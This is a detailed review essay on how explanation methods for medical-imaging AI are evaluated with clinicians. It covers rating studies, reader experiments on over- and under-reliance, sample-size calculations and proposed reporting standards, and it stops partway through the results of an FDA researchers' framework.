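In *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?* (Gulum, Trombley and colleagues, 2024), ten radiologists with 6 to 20 years of experience looked at MRI images with heatmaps, decided whether each showed a lesion, and rated the explanation methods. Some methods also showed how uncertain the highlights were. Average usefulness ratings ranged from 2.0 out of 5 for SHAP to 3.8 for BayLIME, a version of LIME that shows uncertainty, with Grad-CAM at 3.14. Seven of the nine methods scored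 above the midpoint, so the title's "rated poorly" is too strong, although most margins of error are wide.

The review also counts this study as one in which explanations reduced trust. But the radiologists rated their confidence in the model only when they had a heatmap, so there were no ratings without a heatmap to compare with.

It isn't clear what the ratings measure either. The researchers asked the radiologists whether each heatmap helped them understand "why the model's classification was made", but didn't tell them the classification, to avoid bias. The radiologists probably judged whether the heatmap marked a lesion, and their comments support this. They wanted the whole lesion highlighted to feel confident in the classification, but considered half of it enough to justify the classification. These are opinions about plausibility, which researchers could have measured with an overlap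 score.

Gulum and colleagues found no validated questionnaire for explanation methods, so they wrote their own. A machine learning researcher and two medical specialists drafted it, and two radiologists approved it. This process checks whether the wording makes sense, but not whether the answers measure understanding.

The paper by Trombley and colleagues contains an identical table of ratings for understanding, confidence and justification, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence. The averages in that table may also leave out some answers. Neither ten nor forty whole-number ratings can average 3.14 or 3.71, but seven can (22/7 and 26/7), and all twelve averages in the table fit a group of seven.

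Trombley and colleagues concluded that perceived quality is related to actual quality, because lesion detection was best with the highest-rated method. SHAP is a counterexample in the 2024 paper. Radiologists rated it the least useful of the nine methods, yet it was one of two that the paper singles out for improving their diagnoses. Neither result is firm, because there were only about forty readings per method.

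*Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI* (Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose output comes with explanations in words and pictures, based on the features from PI-RADS, the standard system for scoring prostate MRI. Experts judged 1,080 of 1,352 explanations (80%) accurate. When non-expert readers used the system on lesions in the middle PI-RADS category, their confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5.

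That figure measures confidence in their own assessment, not their rating of the explanation. The assistance also included both the model's classification and its reasons, whereas participants in the heatmap study saw no classification. Radiologists may well prefer reasons in the terms they use every day, but nobody has shown this by giving the same readers both kinds of explanation for the same prostate scans and asking the same questions about each.

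### Fifty-one studies with clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues published their systematic review in May 2026. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and examined the full text of more than 200 papers. They rejected 90 because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. Of the 51 studies they kept, 23 date from 2025. The median number of clinicians per study was 10. In 37 studies, the explanations included some that assign importance to parts of the input, as heatmaps do.

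For each property, the reviewers counted the studies that had measured it explicitly, for instance with a rating scale or a count of correct diagnoses, and classified the results:

| Property | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 (76%) | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
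| Actionability | 22 | 20 (91%) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 (78%) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The meaning of "positive" varies by row. For actionability, it mostly means that clinicians said the explanation would be useful in their work, not that it changed what they did. For preference, it means that they clearly preferred one method, even if they liked none of them.

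The safety row covers experiments on whether clinicians accept wrong outputs. Both positive results come from the same research group and from designs made specifically to prevent over-reliance, such as showing the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. Six studies are too few for a general conclusion, but safety is the only property without a majority of positive results, and the one that researchers measured least.

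The reviewers found that 21 studies (41%) had collected experts' impressions or survey answers without measuring diagnostic behaviour. At most 30 studies could therefore have measured it, but the table lists 34 under "decisions", perhaps partly because the reviewers also counted agreement between clinicians and the AI as a measure of decisions. Agreement rises even when a clinician accepts a wrong answer from the AI, so the 68% may overstate how often diagnoses improved. The search would also have favoured rating studies over experiments that measured only accuracy, because its terms included "surveys" and "questionnaires".

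The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. They put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in this group, however good its design, so the figure partly reflects how small the studies were. The risk groups (31 high, 13 moderate and 8 low) add up to 52 studies instead of 51, as do the four types of study design, but these errors are too small to change the overall picture.

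A more serious problem is that the participants in the study the reviewers consider most rigorous were not medical experts. It was the only study that calculated how many participants it needed and then randomly assigned them to different explanations. Its 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to LIME and LRP heatmaps and reported more trust and better understanding. The review was meant to cover clinicians, but it includes these participants in its total of 861. Without them, the average number of participants per study falls from 17 to 15.

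This weakens the review's case for example-based explanations, since that study is its strongest evidence for them. A counterfactual image can teach a layperson what a disease looks like, which a radiologist already knows. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, advise against using lay participants for this kind of evaluation in medicine. Their survey covers 31 studies of clinical software, not all of it for imaging. They found that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence, but often made the work more mentally demanding.

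### Why more trust is not a benefit in itself

Like plausibility, trust helps only if it is higher when the AI is right. Suppose that, without explanations, radiologists rate their trust in a classifier at 3.5 out of 5 when it is right and 2.5 when it is wrong. With heatmaps, the ratings rise to 4.3 and 4.1. A study that averaged over all cases would report a clear gain in trust. But the difference in trust between right and wrong outputs would have shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, so the radiologists would be worse at telling which outputs to reject.

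Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians in which prototypes and concept scores raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. Wysocki and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong about a complex case, explanations rightly lowered experienced clinicians' trust, but less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. Averaging the two groups' results would have hidden that the less experienced clinicians were more at risk of being misled.

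An explanation can succeed by lowering trust, as when a heatmap highlights a chest tube, so the radiologist discounts the AI's output. A study that treats higher trust as always better would count that explanation as a failure.

Trust ratings may also have little to do with what an explanation contains. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) compared clinicians' reasons for a diagnosis with an AI's. When clinicians and the AI agreed on the diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if its reasons overlapped with their own, but the correlation was only 0.087 over 871 images. Overlap therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks of the trust scores.

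Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by reporting trust separately for right and wrong outputs and recording what clinicians do as well as how they feel. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of ten sonographers, measures both their trust in the model and whether they relied on it appropriately.

### Where ratings help

Ratings and comments are most useful while developers can still change the design. In the study by Gulum and colleagues, radiologists gave feedback that a deletion score could not have provided. They found noisy heatmaps distracting and wanted the colours laid over the scan. They preferred a graded colour scale, which showed which areas mattered most. They also noticed that the heatmaps often highlighted inflammation of the prostate instead of the lesion.

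Ratings can also show when an explanation has become too complicated. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study summarised by Ud Din and colleagues, researchers gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations from a breast cancer system. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand and did not trust them more.

Specialists can help narrow the choice among several heatmap methods. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* describes a technical screening followed by plausibility ratings from several experts. The experts gave the highest ratings to TRAST, a method introduced in the same study, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

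A low rating for clarity is usually more informative than a high one, because clinicians are probably right when they say they can't read a heatmap but may be mistaken when they say they can. The remedy for a low rating may be a better display rather than a different method, since SHAP's low rating came with some sign of better detection.

Small panels are enough to find such problems. If a display confuses 30% of clinicians, a panel of five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of including at least one of them, and a panel of ten has a 97% chance. But ten clinicians are rarely enough to show that an explanation improves diagnosis by a few percentage points, and a questionnaire can't show that however many people fill it in.

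## Reader studies that measure decisions

Researchers have to measure clinicians' diagnoses to find out whether an explanation improves them. Reader studies do this, but many are small, and some omit the comparison their conclusion depends on.

### Separating the explanation from the AI's answer

Clinicians often do better with an AI's answer, even without an explanation. A study therefore needs to compare clinicians reading unaided, with the AI's answer, and with the answer plus an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the last two conditions.

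In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues used this design with 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training. Each neurosurgeon looked at up to 25 brain MRI scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. Their average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% once they had also seen a heatmap. The rise from the AI's answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further rise from the heatmap was not (p = 0.35).

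The total gain was 6.0 percentage points, and 5.2 of those came before anyone had seen a heatmap. Without the middle condition, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of "explainable AI". Ud Din and colleagues come close to presenting it that way in their review. They list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive effects of explanations on decisions, although they note elsewhere that the heatmaps added no significant improvement.

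Other studies can show that a product helps, but can't separate the effect of its explanation from the effect of its prediction. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists first read breast ultrasound images unaided and then received matched prototypes and a cancer risk score together. Novak (2026) tested software for head CT scans that lists the abnormalities it finds and marks them on the scan.

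A study also needs enough wrong AI outputs. A good classifier makes few mistakes, so an ordinary set of cases hardly tests whether readers notice them. Jin and colleagues' AI was wrong on only 3 of the 25 scans. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, deliberately made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong, half of them too high and half too low. They kept most of the errors small so that the radiologists would not stop trusting the suggestions altogether. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had a higher share of errors because their classifier, which had done well in the laboratory, got only 12 of 21 clinical X-ray examinations right.

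### How the same accuracy can hide more over-reliance

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The table shows what readers do when they see only its answer and when they also see an explanation.

| | AI's answer alone | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers follow the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Readers follow the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 12 |
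| Accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |

With the AI's answer alone, readers correctly follow a right answer in 72 cases and correctly reject a wrong one in 12. With the explanation, those counts are 76 and 8. Readers have become more willing to accept whatever the AI tells them, and over-reliance, meaning acceptance of wrong answers, has risen by half. Accuracy is 84% both times, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no difference.

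Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of right outputs, u is under-reliance (the share of right outputs that readers reject) and o is over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs that they accept), then

accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)(1 − o)

In this example, the explanation makes no difference to accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8). It would raise accuracy from 87% to 89.5% if the AI were right 90% of the time, but lower it from 77% to 71% if the AI were right 57% of the time, like the classifier in the experiment by Rainey and colleagues. The number of wrong outputs that researchers include can therefore determine whether an explanation seems to help or harm.

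Reporting u and o separately avoids this problem, because a hospital can then put the accuracy of its own system into the formula. The result will still be approximate, because readers who see an AI error in one case out of five are probably more suspicious than readers who see one in fifty, so over-reliance may be higher in a clinic than in an experiment. The formula also treats all errors alike, although following the AI and missing a cancer usually does more harm than following it and ordering an unnecessary scan.

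### What the neurosurgeons did when the AI disagreed

Jin and colleagues published counts of right and wrong answers for the 759 readings that have an answer in all three conditions. These make it possible to calculate reliance:

| | Unaided | With AI's answer | With heatmap added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader wrong when the AI was right (670 readings) | 94 (14%) | 58 (9%) | 54 (8%) |
| Reader wrong when the AI was wrong (89 readings) | 39 (44%) | 47 (53%) | 46 (52%) |
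| Accuracy over all readings | 82.5% | 86.2% | 86.8% |

(The last row differs from the published averages because those give every neurosurgeon equal weight, including some who dropped out after two scans.)

When the AI was wrong, the neurosurgeons gave the same answer as the AI 53% of the time, but they had already made the same mistake on 44% of these readings before they saw its answer. Some scans are misleading for both people and software, so researchers need an unaided condition to distinguish shared errors from over-reliance on the AI.

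A better measure counts only the cases where the reader and the AI initially disagreed. There were 144 such readings, and the AI was right on 94 of them. The neurosurgeons kept their own wrong answer on 58 of those 94, an under-reliance rate of 62%. On the other 50, they gave up a right answer 8 times, an over-reliance rate of 16%. They settled on the right answer in 54% of the disagreements, but would have been right in 65% had they always followed the AI.

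By this measure, the neurosurgeons' bigger problem was ignoring good advice. *Calibrating Reliance* describes the same pattern in simulations covering six diagnostic tasks with over 300 medical professionals, who also answered before seeing the AI's advice. Their accuracy rose by only two percentage points on average. They rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, and rejecting good advice had worse consequences.

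A useful heatmap would have helped the neurosurgeons decide when to accept the AI's answer over their own. The heatmaps changed only 13 of the 759 answers, nine for the better and four for the worse. If heatmaps were as likely to harm as to help, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time. When the AI was wrong, neurosurgeons abandoned its error three times after seeing the heatmap and adopted an AI error twice.

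Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad for these heatmaps because it was the most faithful to their model of 16 explanation methods in computed tests. Even so, the heatmaps did not detectably improve accuracy. The team attributes this to the heatmaps giving no reasons and describing no clinical features, which left the neurosurgeons with little to help them spot a wrong answer.

The evidence on over-reliance is thin, though, because all 89 readings in which the AI was wrong come from three scans, and the team questions the reference diagnosis for one of them.

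### Order, memory and reading time

The neurosurgeons answered unaided, then with the AI's answer, then with the heatmap, always in that order. This is efficient because each reader serves as their own comparison within minutes, but readers also looked at the scan again when they saw the heatmap. Five of the 13 changes made after seeing the heatmap came from readers who had just agreed with the AI, and these could just as well have been second thoughts as effects of the heatmap. A control group that looked again without a heatmap would show how many answers change anyway.

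HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which people relied on the AI more if they saw explanations before forming their own view. Asking readers to answer first may therefore be a good safeguard in the clinic. But an experiment that does this probably measures less over-reliance than occurs among clinicians whose software shows its result as soon as they open the scan.

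Researchers can avoid the fixed order with a crossover design, in which each reader sees the same cases under every condition, in separate sessions and in random order. The sessions have to be far enough apart for readers to forget the cases. Researchers can also assign readers to different conditions at random, as Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did. Nobody then sees a case twice, but differences between the groups of readers make the result less precise.

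An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged could still be useful if it saved time, but studies need to report speed alongside accuracy. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research on computer-aided detection, a forerunner of today's AI, in which radiologists who saw the software's marks from the start read faster but missed more. An explanation could also slow readers down but make them more accurate, by prompting them to stop and check a doubtful answer.

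### Explanations that did not help

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists, who each gave a suspicion score to each breast on 15 mammograms. The radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions from the AI, whether or not they had explanations. The study's evidence on heatmaps is limited because the 92 radiologists took part in two separate experiments, and only one compared the AI's suggestion alone with a suggestion plus a heatmap, or plus a heatmap and a list of case attributes. The other experiment gave everyone all the explanations and varied an introductory video about the strengths or weaknesses of AI.

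A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand over the areas most likely to look diseased, so they didn't come from a model either. They were presumably plausible even when the suggestion was wrong, the kind of explanation Jacovi and Goldberg consider most dangerous. A model's heatmap might sometimes expose an error by highlighting an obviously irrelevant area. The experiment is good evidence that a sensible-looking heatmap doesn't protect radiologists from bad advice, but weaker evidence about heatmaps that reflect what a model used.

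More detailed explanations can make diagnoses less accurate. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 28 clinicians in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* did best with the simplest version of a breast cancer system, and became less accurate as it added confidence scores, then maps of the tumour's location, then more elaborate maps. Elsewhere, the reviewers call this a fall in diagnostic agreement, which is not the same as a fall in accuracy if the AI was sometimes wrong.

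The *Nature Medicine* experiment points the same way. According to HospiMedica, clinicians performed best when they saw only the model's prediction.

Almost all of this work takes place outside the clinic. In one exception, also described by Ud Din and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays while treating patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reviewers report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because the heatmaps arrived with the predictions, the study can't separate their effects. It also doesn't prove that the physicians ignored the system, since they may already have agreed with it. The same review mentions a three-centre study of narrowed neck arteries in which diagnosis improved with real-time explanations.

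A heatmap sometimes seems to help only when paired with other information. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists judged suspicious breast lesions. A heatmap alone did not raise their accuracy, but a heatmap with the algorithm's stated certainty raised it by 2.8%. The certainty may account for most of that gain, since it had the greatest influence on whether the radiologists changed a diagnosis. They found the heatmaps unintuitive because these mostly highlighted the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while they were looking at the lesion itself. Only four radiologists took part, according to Ud Din and colleagues.

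### Explanations that helped

The largest positive result concerns bleeding inside the skull. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a crossover trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians each reviewed 50 head CT scans without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the cases. The design matches that of *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), so both almost certainly describe the same trial.

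Gaube and colleagues found that annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. Yesil gives the improvement as an odds ratio of 1.84 (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28), which would raise an accuracy of 80% to 88%. This ratio compares correct, annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the prediction and leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of the annotations. The finding on under-reliance is more relevant but isn't quantified.

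Correct annotated advice saved an average of 1.8 seconds per scan compared with unaided reading. The 95% interval ran from 3.8 seconds saved to 0.2 seconds lost, so any saving was small.

The trial's main conclusion is that rejecting correct advice reduced accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. This is partly because the AI was right on 40 scans and wrong on 10, so readers had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice. Rejecting 10% of the correct advice (under-reliance) would lose as many correct diagnoses as accepting 40% of the wrong advice (over-reliance). With a less accurate AI, the conclusion could reverse.

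Two smaller experiments tried to make readers think before agreeing with the AI. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap over the image. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. They were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched whether the AI was right. Both experiments come from the same research group, so other teams need to repeat them. The reviewers suggest that these formats work because clinicians have to compare alternatives, whereas they can look at a highlighted region passively.

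### What might reconcile the results

The results are just as mixed in medicine as a whole. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 clinicians, most of which involved images or video. Thirteen of the studies measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

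The type of explanation probably accounts for some of this. A reader can check an annotation around a suspected bleed by looking for blood there. The neurosurgeons' heatmaps showed which regions influenced the model's output but not which features in them mattered, and the location alone isn't enough to determine a tumour's grade. This would explain why marks on the image help more with finding an abnormality than with classifying it.

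Studies do not consistently favor similar cases over heatmaps. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, but some sonographers did worse when they also saw prototypes. An experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of explanation more directly. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong. Each piece of advice came with either highlighted parts of the image (a "local" explanation) or similar earlier images (a "global" one). Jackson and colleagues mention one study in which local explanations improved performance more than global ones, though they use "global" for information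 about the model as a whole.

The effect of a written explanation can also depend on its format. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from large language models on radiology cases. According to the summary in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists were most accurate when the model explained its answer step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use every day, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. This result doesn't fit well with the theory that showing alternatives makes people think harder. Perhaps a list of alternatives only helps if it includes the evidence against each one.

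Experts and non-experts sometimes benefit differently from AI assistance. In the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, it helped both groups about equally in nine cases, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports that emergency and internal medicine physicians may gain the most. Non-experts have more room to improve, but they are less able to reject a bad explanation. In one study in the review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. Rainey and colleagues found that heatmaps and AI diagnoses improved the overall accuracy of 94 radiographers and students, but not when the AI was wrong, and not for students looking at abnormal X-rays.

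Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI improved the performance of some radiologists and worsened that of others. The result of a study with only a handful of readers may therefore depend on who happened to take part.

Whether the AI was right may best explain why the studies' results differ. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations made clinicians accept more correct advice, and three in which wrong advice did more harm with an explanation than without one. Explanations could produce both results simply by making advice more persuasive. The overall result would then depend on the AI's accuracy, as in the worked example, and studies with different numbers of planted errors would get different results even if their readers behaved identically. Persuasion can't explain every result, though, because explanations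 of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in two other studies in the review.

### How many readings a clear answer takes

Chance could also produce much of the disagreement, because most of these studies are far too small to detect the effects they look for. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of independent readings needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

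Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (a power of 80%). For the neurosurgeons' rise from 87.7% to 88.5%, n is about 25,700. Jin and colleagues planned 875 readings per condition and recorded 759 with the AI. Their result therefore makes a large benefit from heatmaps unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

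Pairing lowers the figure. When the same reader judges the same scan with and without the heatmap, the difficulty of the scan and the skill of the reader largely cancel out. Only the readings that switch between right and wrong carry information, so if d is their share of the total, the number of pairs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / (p₂ − p₁)²

Among the neurosurgeons, d was 13/759, or 1.7%, so the study would need about 2,100 pairs. d was low partly because the order of the readings was fixed, and people seldom change an answer they gave a minute ago. If the two readings were weeks apart, readers would often change their answers for reasons unrelated to the heatmap. If d rose to 10%, the study would need about 12,300 pairs.

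Clustering pushes the number back up. Twenty-five readings from one neurosurgeon are worth less than 25 readings from different people, because a person who tends to trust heatmaps will do so repeatedly. With m readings per reader, researchers multiply the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation that is due to differences between readers. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* gives some idea of its size. The study recorded whether radiologists changed their assessments of lung nodules after seeing AI results. Differences between radiologists accounted for about 3% of the variation in whether they changed the nodules they had marked, and about 20% for the estimated probability of cancer. With 25 readings each, those values would raise the 2,100 pairs to about 3,600 or 12,200, which means roughly 145 or 490 neurosurgeons.

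Readings of the same scan are clustered too. The standard approach, multi-reader multi-case analysis, accounts for both kinds of clustering. If R readers all read the same C cases under both conditions, the uncertainty in the explanation's average effect is

variance = σ_R²/R + σ_C²/C + σ_RC²/(R × C)

where σ_R² describes how much the effect varies between readers, σ_C² how much it varies between cases, and σ_RC² the remaining variation. Recruiting more readers does nothing to the middle term. Suppose the benefit of a heatmap varies between scans with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 25 scans, the choice of scans alone then adds a standard error of 2 points, more than twice the 0.8-point gain that Jin and colleagues observed. Even with unlimited readers, detecting that gain would take over 1,200 scans.

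Jin and colleagues compared the neurosurgeons' average scores and did not treat the scans as a sample. Their p-values therefore apply to other neurosurgeons reading the same 25 scans. A claim about new patients would need a wider margin of error.

Few hospitals would buy software for a gain of 0.8 points, so researchers could aim to detect a larger one. Detecting a rise from 87.7% to 90.7% would take about 1,700 independent readings per condition. Over-reliance may be even easier to study, because it can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same. Detecting the rise from 40% to 60% in the worked example would take only about 95 independent readings of wrong outputs per condition. Jin and colleagues had 89, but these came from only three scans. The head CT trial had 1,250 per condition, from ten scans, if every participant finished.

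## Proposed standards and the parts still missing

Few developers could afford a reader study of that size for every new explanation method. Several groups have therefore proposed standards for screening explanations before clinicians test them and for reporting the results, but none is generally accepted. Ud Din and colleagues found that the lack of a standard framework limited direct comparison between methods in the studies they reviewed. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, hospitals also have no meaningful way to compare the explanations when two companies both advertise explainable software.

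### Five criteria and sixteen heatmap methods

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) proposed five criteria, based partly on a survey of 30 neurosurgeons. They then tested 16 heatmap methods against the criteria.

| Criterion | How to test it | Result for heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Show sketches of the explanation to clinicians | Met |
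| Clinical relevance | Ask clinicians whether it fits the way they reason | Partly met |
| Truthfulness (faithfulness) | Remove highlighted features, or use images with a known answer | Not met |
| Informative plausibility | Check that explanations look more plausible when the AI is right | Not met |
| Computational efficiency | Time the software | Met by most methods |

According to *Evaluating Explainability*, most of these measurements involve people, but only the first two criteria need clinicians to take part. Software can test the other three, although plausibility usually requires expert annotations.

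Heatmaps only partly met the second criterion because they show a location without describing what is there. The highlighted areas puzzled the neurosurgeons even when the areas matched their own knowledge.

To test truthfulness, the team trained networks to grade gliomas on brain MRI and to find tears in the knee's cartilage pads. They ran a deletion test and subtracted each method's area under the curve from the area for random order, so a score of 0 means no better than chance. On the brain scans, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.53 and Grad-CAM scored 0.22. On the knee scans, none of the 12 methods scored above 0. The knee networks were fairly weak, with a test AUC of 0.79, which left less room for a good heatmap to beat random order. Even so, the brain results would have given a developer no reason to expect the same method to work on knees.

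The team also made artificial brain scans in which only the tumour's shape on one type of MRI image determined the network's answer. The best method, Guided Backpropagation, placed 49% of its highlighting for that image type inside the tumour. SmoothGrad placed only 3% there, although it had been best at showing which image types mattered on real scans. The later study of 35 neurosurgeons used SmoothGrad, so a different choice of test could have led to a different heatmap in that experiment.

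Informative plausibility is the most original of the five criteria. On the brain scans, occlusion, which covers each part of the image in turn, showed the largest gap, with a median plausibility score of 0.55 for right outputs and 0.24 for wrong ones. However, the two sets of scores overlapped too much for a clinician to reliably spot errors with them. Each map also took about 29 minutes to compute. On the knee scans, no method showed a significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong outputs.

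Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods was suitable for clinical use. But they set no pass mark and noted that the required level of truthfulness may depend on the task, so another team could judge a score of 0.53 more favourably.

### A checklist for any clinical AI

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, list 14 items that developers should assess or report for any AI system that supports clinical decisions. The first is the purpose of the explanation. Clinicians rate the next three on four-point scales:

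- domain relevance, from "very irrelevant" to "very relevant"
- coherence with clinical reasoning, from "very incoherent" to "very coherent"
- actionability, from "not actionable" to "highly actionable".

These scales have no midpoint, so a neutral rater has to lean one way. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts. They advise against adding the three ratings together, because an explanation can be relevant without being actionable. For example, a long hospital stay may predict that a patient will get worse, but doctors can't undo the stay.

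Data scientists do most of the remaining work. They report how correct, certain and consistent the explanations are, whether the explanations reveal bias, and how they differ between right and wrong outputs. Passing the checklist mostly means completing the assessment and disclosing the results. The checklist's users decide how relevant or actionable an explanation must be, because that depends on its purpose.

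The checklist has a serious gap for medical images because no item requires a deletion test, a randomisation test or a task with a known answer. Brankovic and colleagues suggest IoU and hit rate as measures of "correctness", and hit rate again as a measure of domain relevance, but both metrics measure plausibility. A heatmap that traced the edge of the lung could do well on relevance, coherence and correctness even if the classifier had used only the chest tube.

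Brankovic and colleagues call the checklist provisional. They plan to register it with the EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines for health research, and to refine it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions to reach a consensus. The Delphi process could settle what developers ought to report, but experiments would be needed to show that any of the recommended metrics predicts better diagnoses.

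### Frameworks that include users and tasks

XIMED, a framework from 2025, combines computed scores with a clinician study, so researchers can see whether a method that scores well also affects the people who use it. In *XIME3D*, Karagoz, Özçelebi and Meratnia (2026) propose a framework for three-dimensional scans that focuses on the model. They point out that researchers often use two-dimensional images or already prepared data, whereas hospital software has to process the raw scan first. That step could alter a heatmap even if the explanation method stayed the same.

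Savage, Sulam and colleagues published a broader framework in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2026. They require an explanation to be technically robust and to suit both its users and the clinical task. They divide the work among developers, vendors and hospitals. Hospitals, for instance, would validate the explanations locally and keep monitoring them.

Technical robustness includes a clear definition of "important". A region is sufficient if the model gives the same output from that region alone, and necessary if removing it changes the output. When a patient has fluid around both lungs, either side may be sufficient for the diagnosis while neither is necessary. Insertion mainly tests whether the highlighted regions are sufficient, and deletion mainly tests whether they are necessary, which is one reason the two tests can disagree.

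The most useful form of explanation depends on the task. A surgeon planning a biopsy needs a location, and a doctor monitoring a widened aorta needs a measurement. Software that estimates a child's bone age has no single abnormality to mark, so similar cases or counterfactual images would suit it better.

The requirement that explanations suit the user is harder to reconcile with a fixed standard. Savage and colleagues suggest that developers could use clinicians' feedback to adapt the style, detail or timing of explanations. But clinicians may prefer whatever looks convincing, so training on their preferences could also make explanations of wrong outputs more persuasive. Test results may also stop being valid once the software adapts. The framework partly addresses this by requiring hospitals to recheck reliability as the explanations change.

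### The framework from FDA researchers

The January 2026 framework in *Evaluating Explainability* is the most concrete proposal for device makers. Its developers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but the article carries a disclaimer that it does not represent FDA policy.

One proposed standard is a scorecard to accompany each product. The descriptive part covers the explanation method and its software version, the intended users and task, known failures, and how the developer validated the method. The quantitative part reports consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. Tests of the first three can use existing images. A method that passes them goes on to a study of usefulness with medical professionals.

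The researchers demonstrated the first three tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could repeat the same image at several radiation doses, which would be unethical with patients. They tested a lesion detector on smaller lesions than it had been trained on, so that it would make some mistakes.

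They compared two heatmap methods. Eigen-CAM displays the main pattern in the network's feature maps, while Ablation-CAM removes parts of the network and measures how the output changes. The results for each criterion were as follows:

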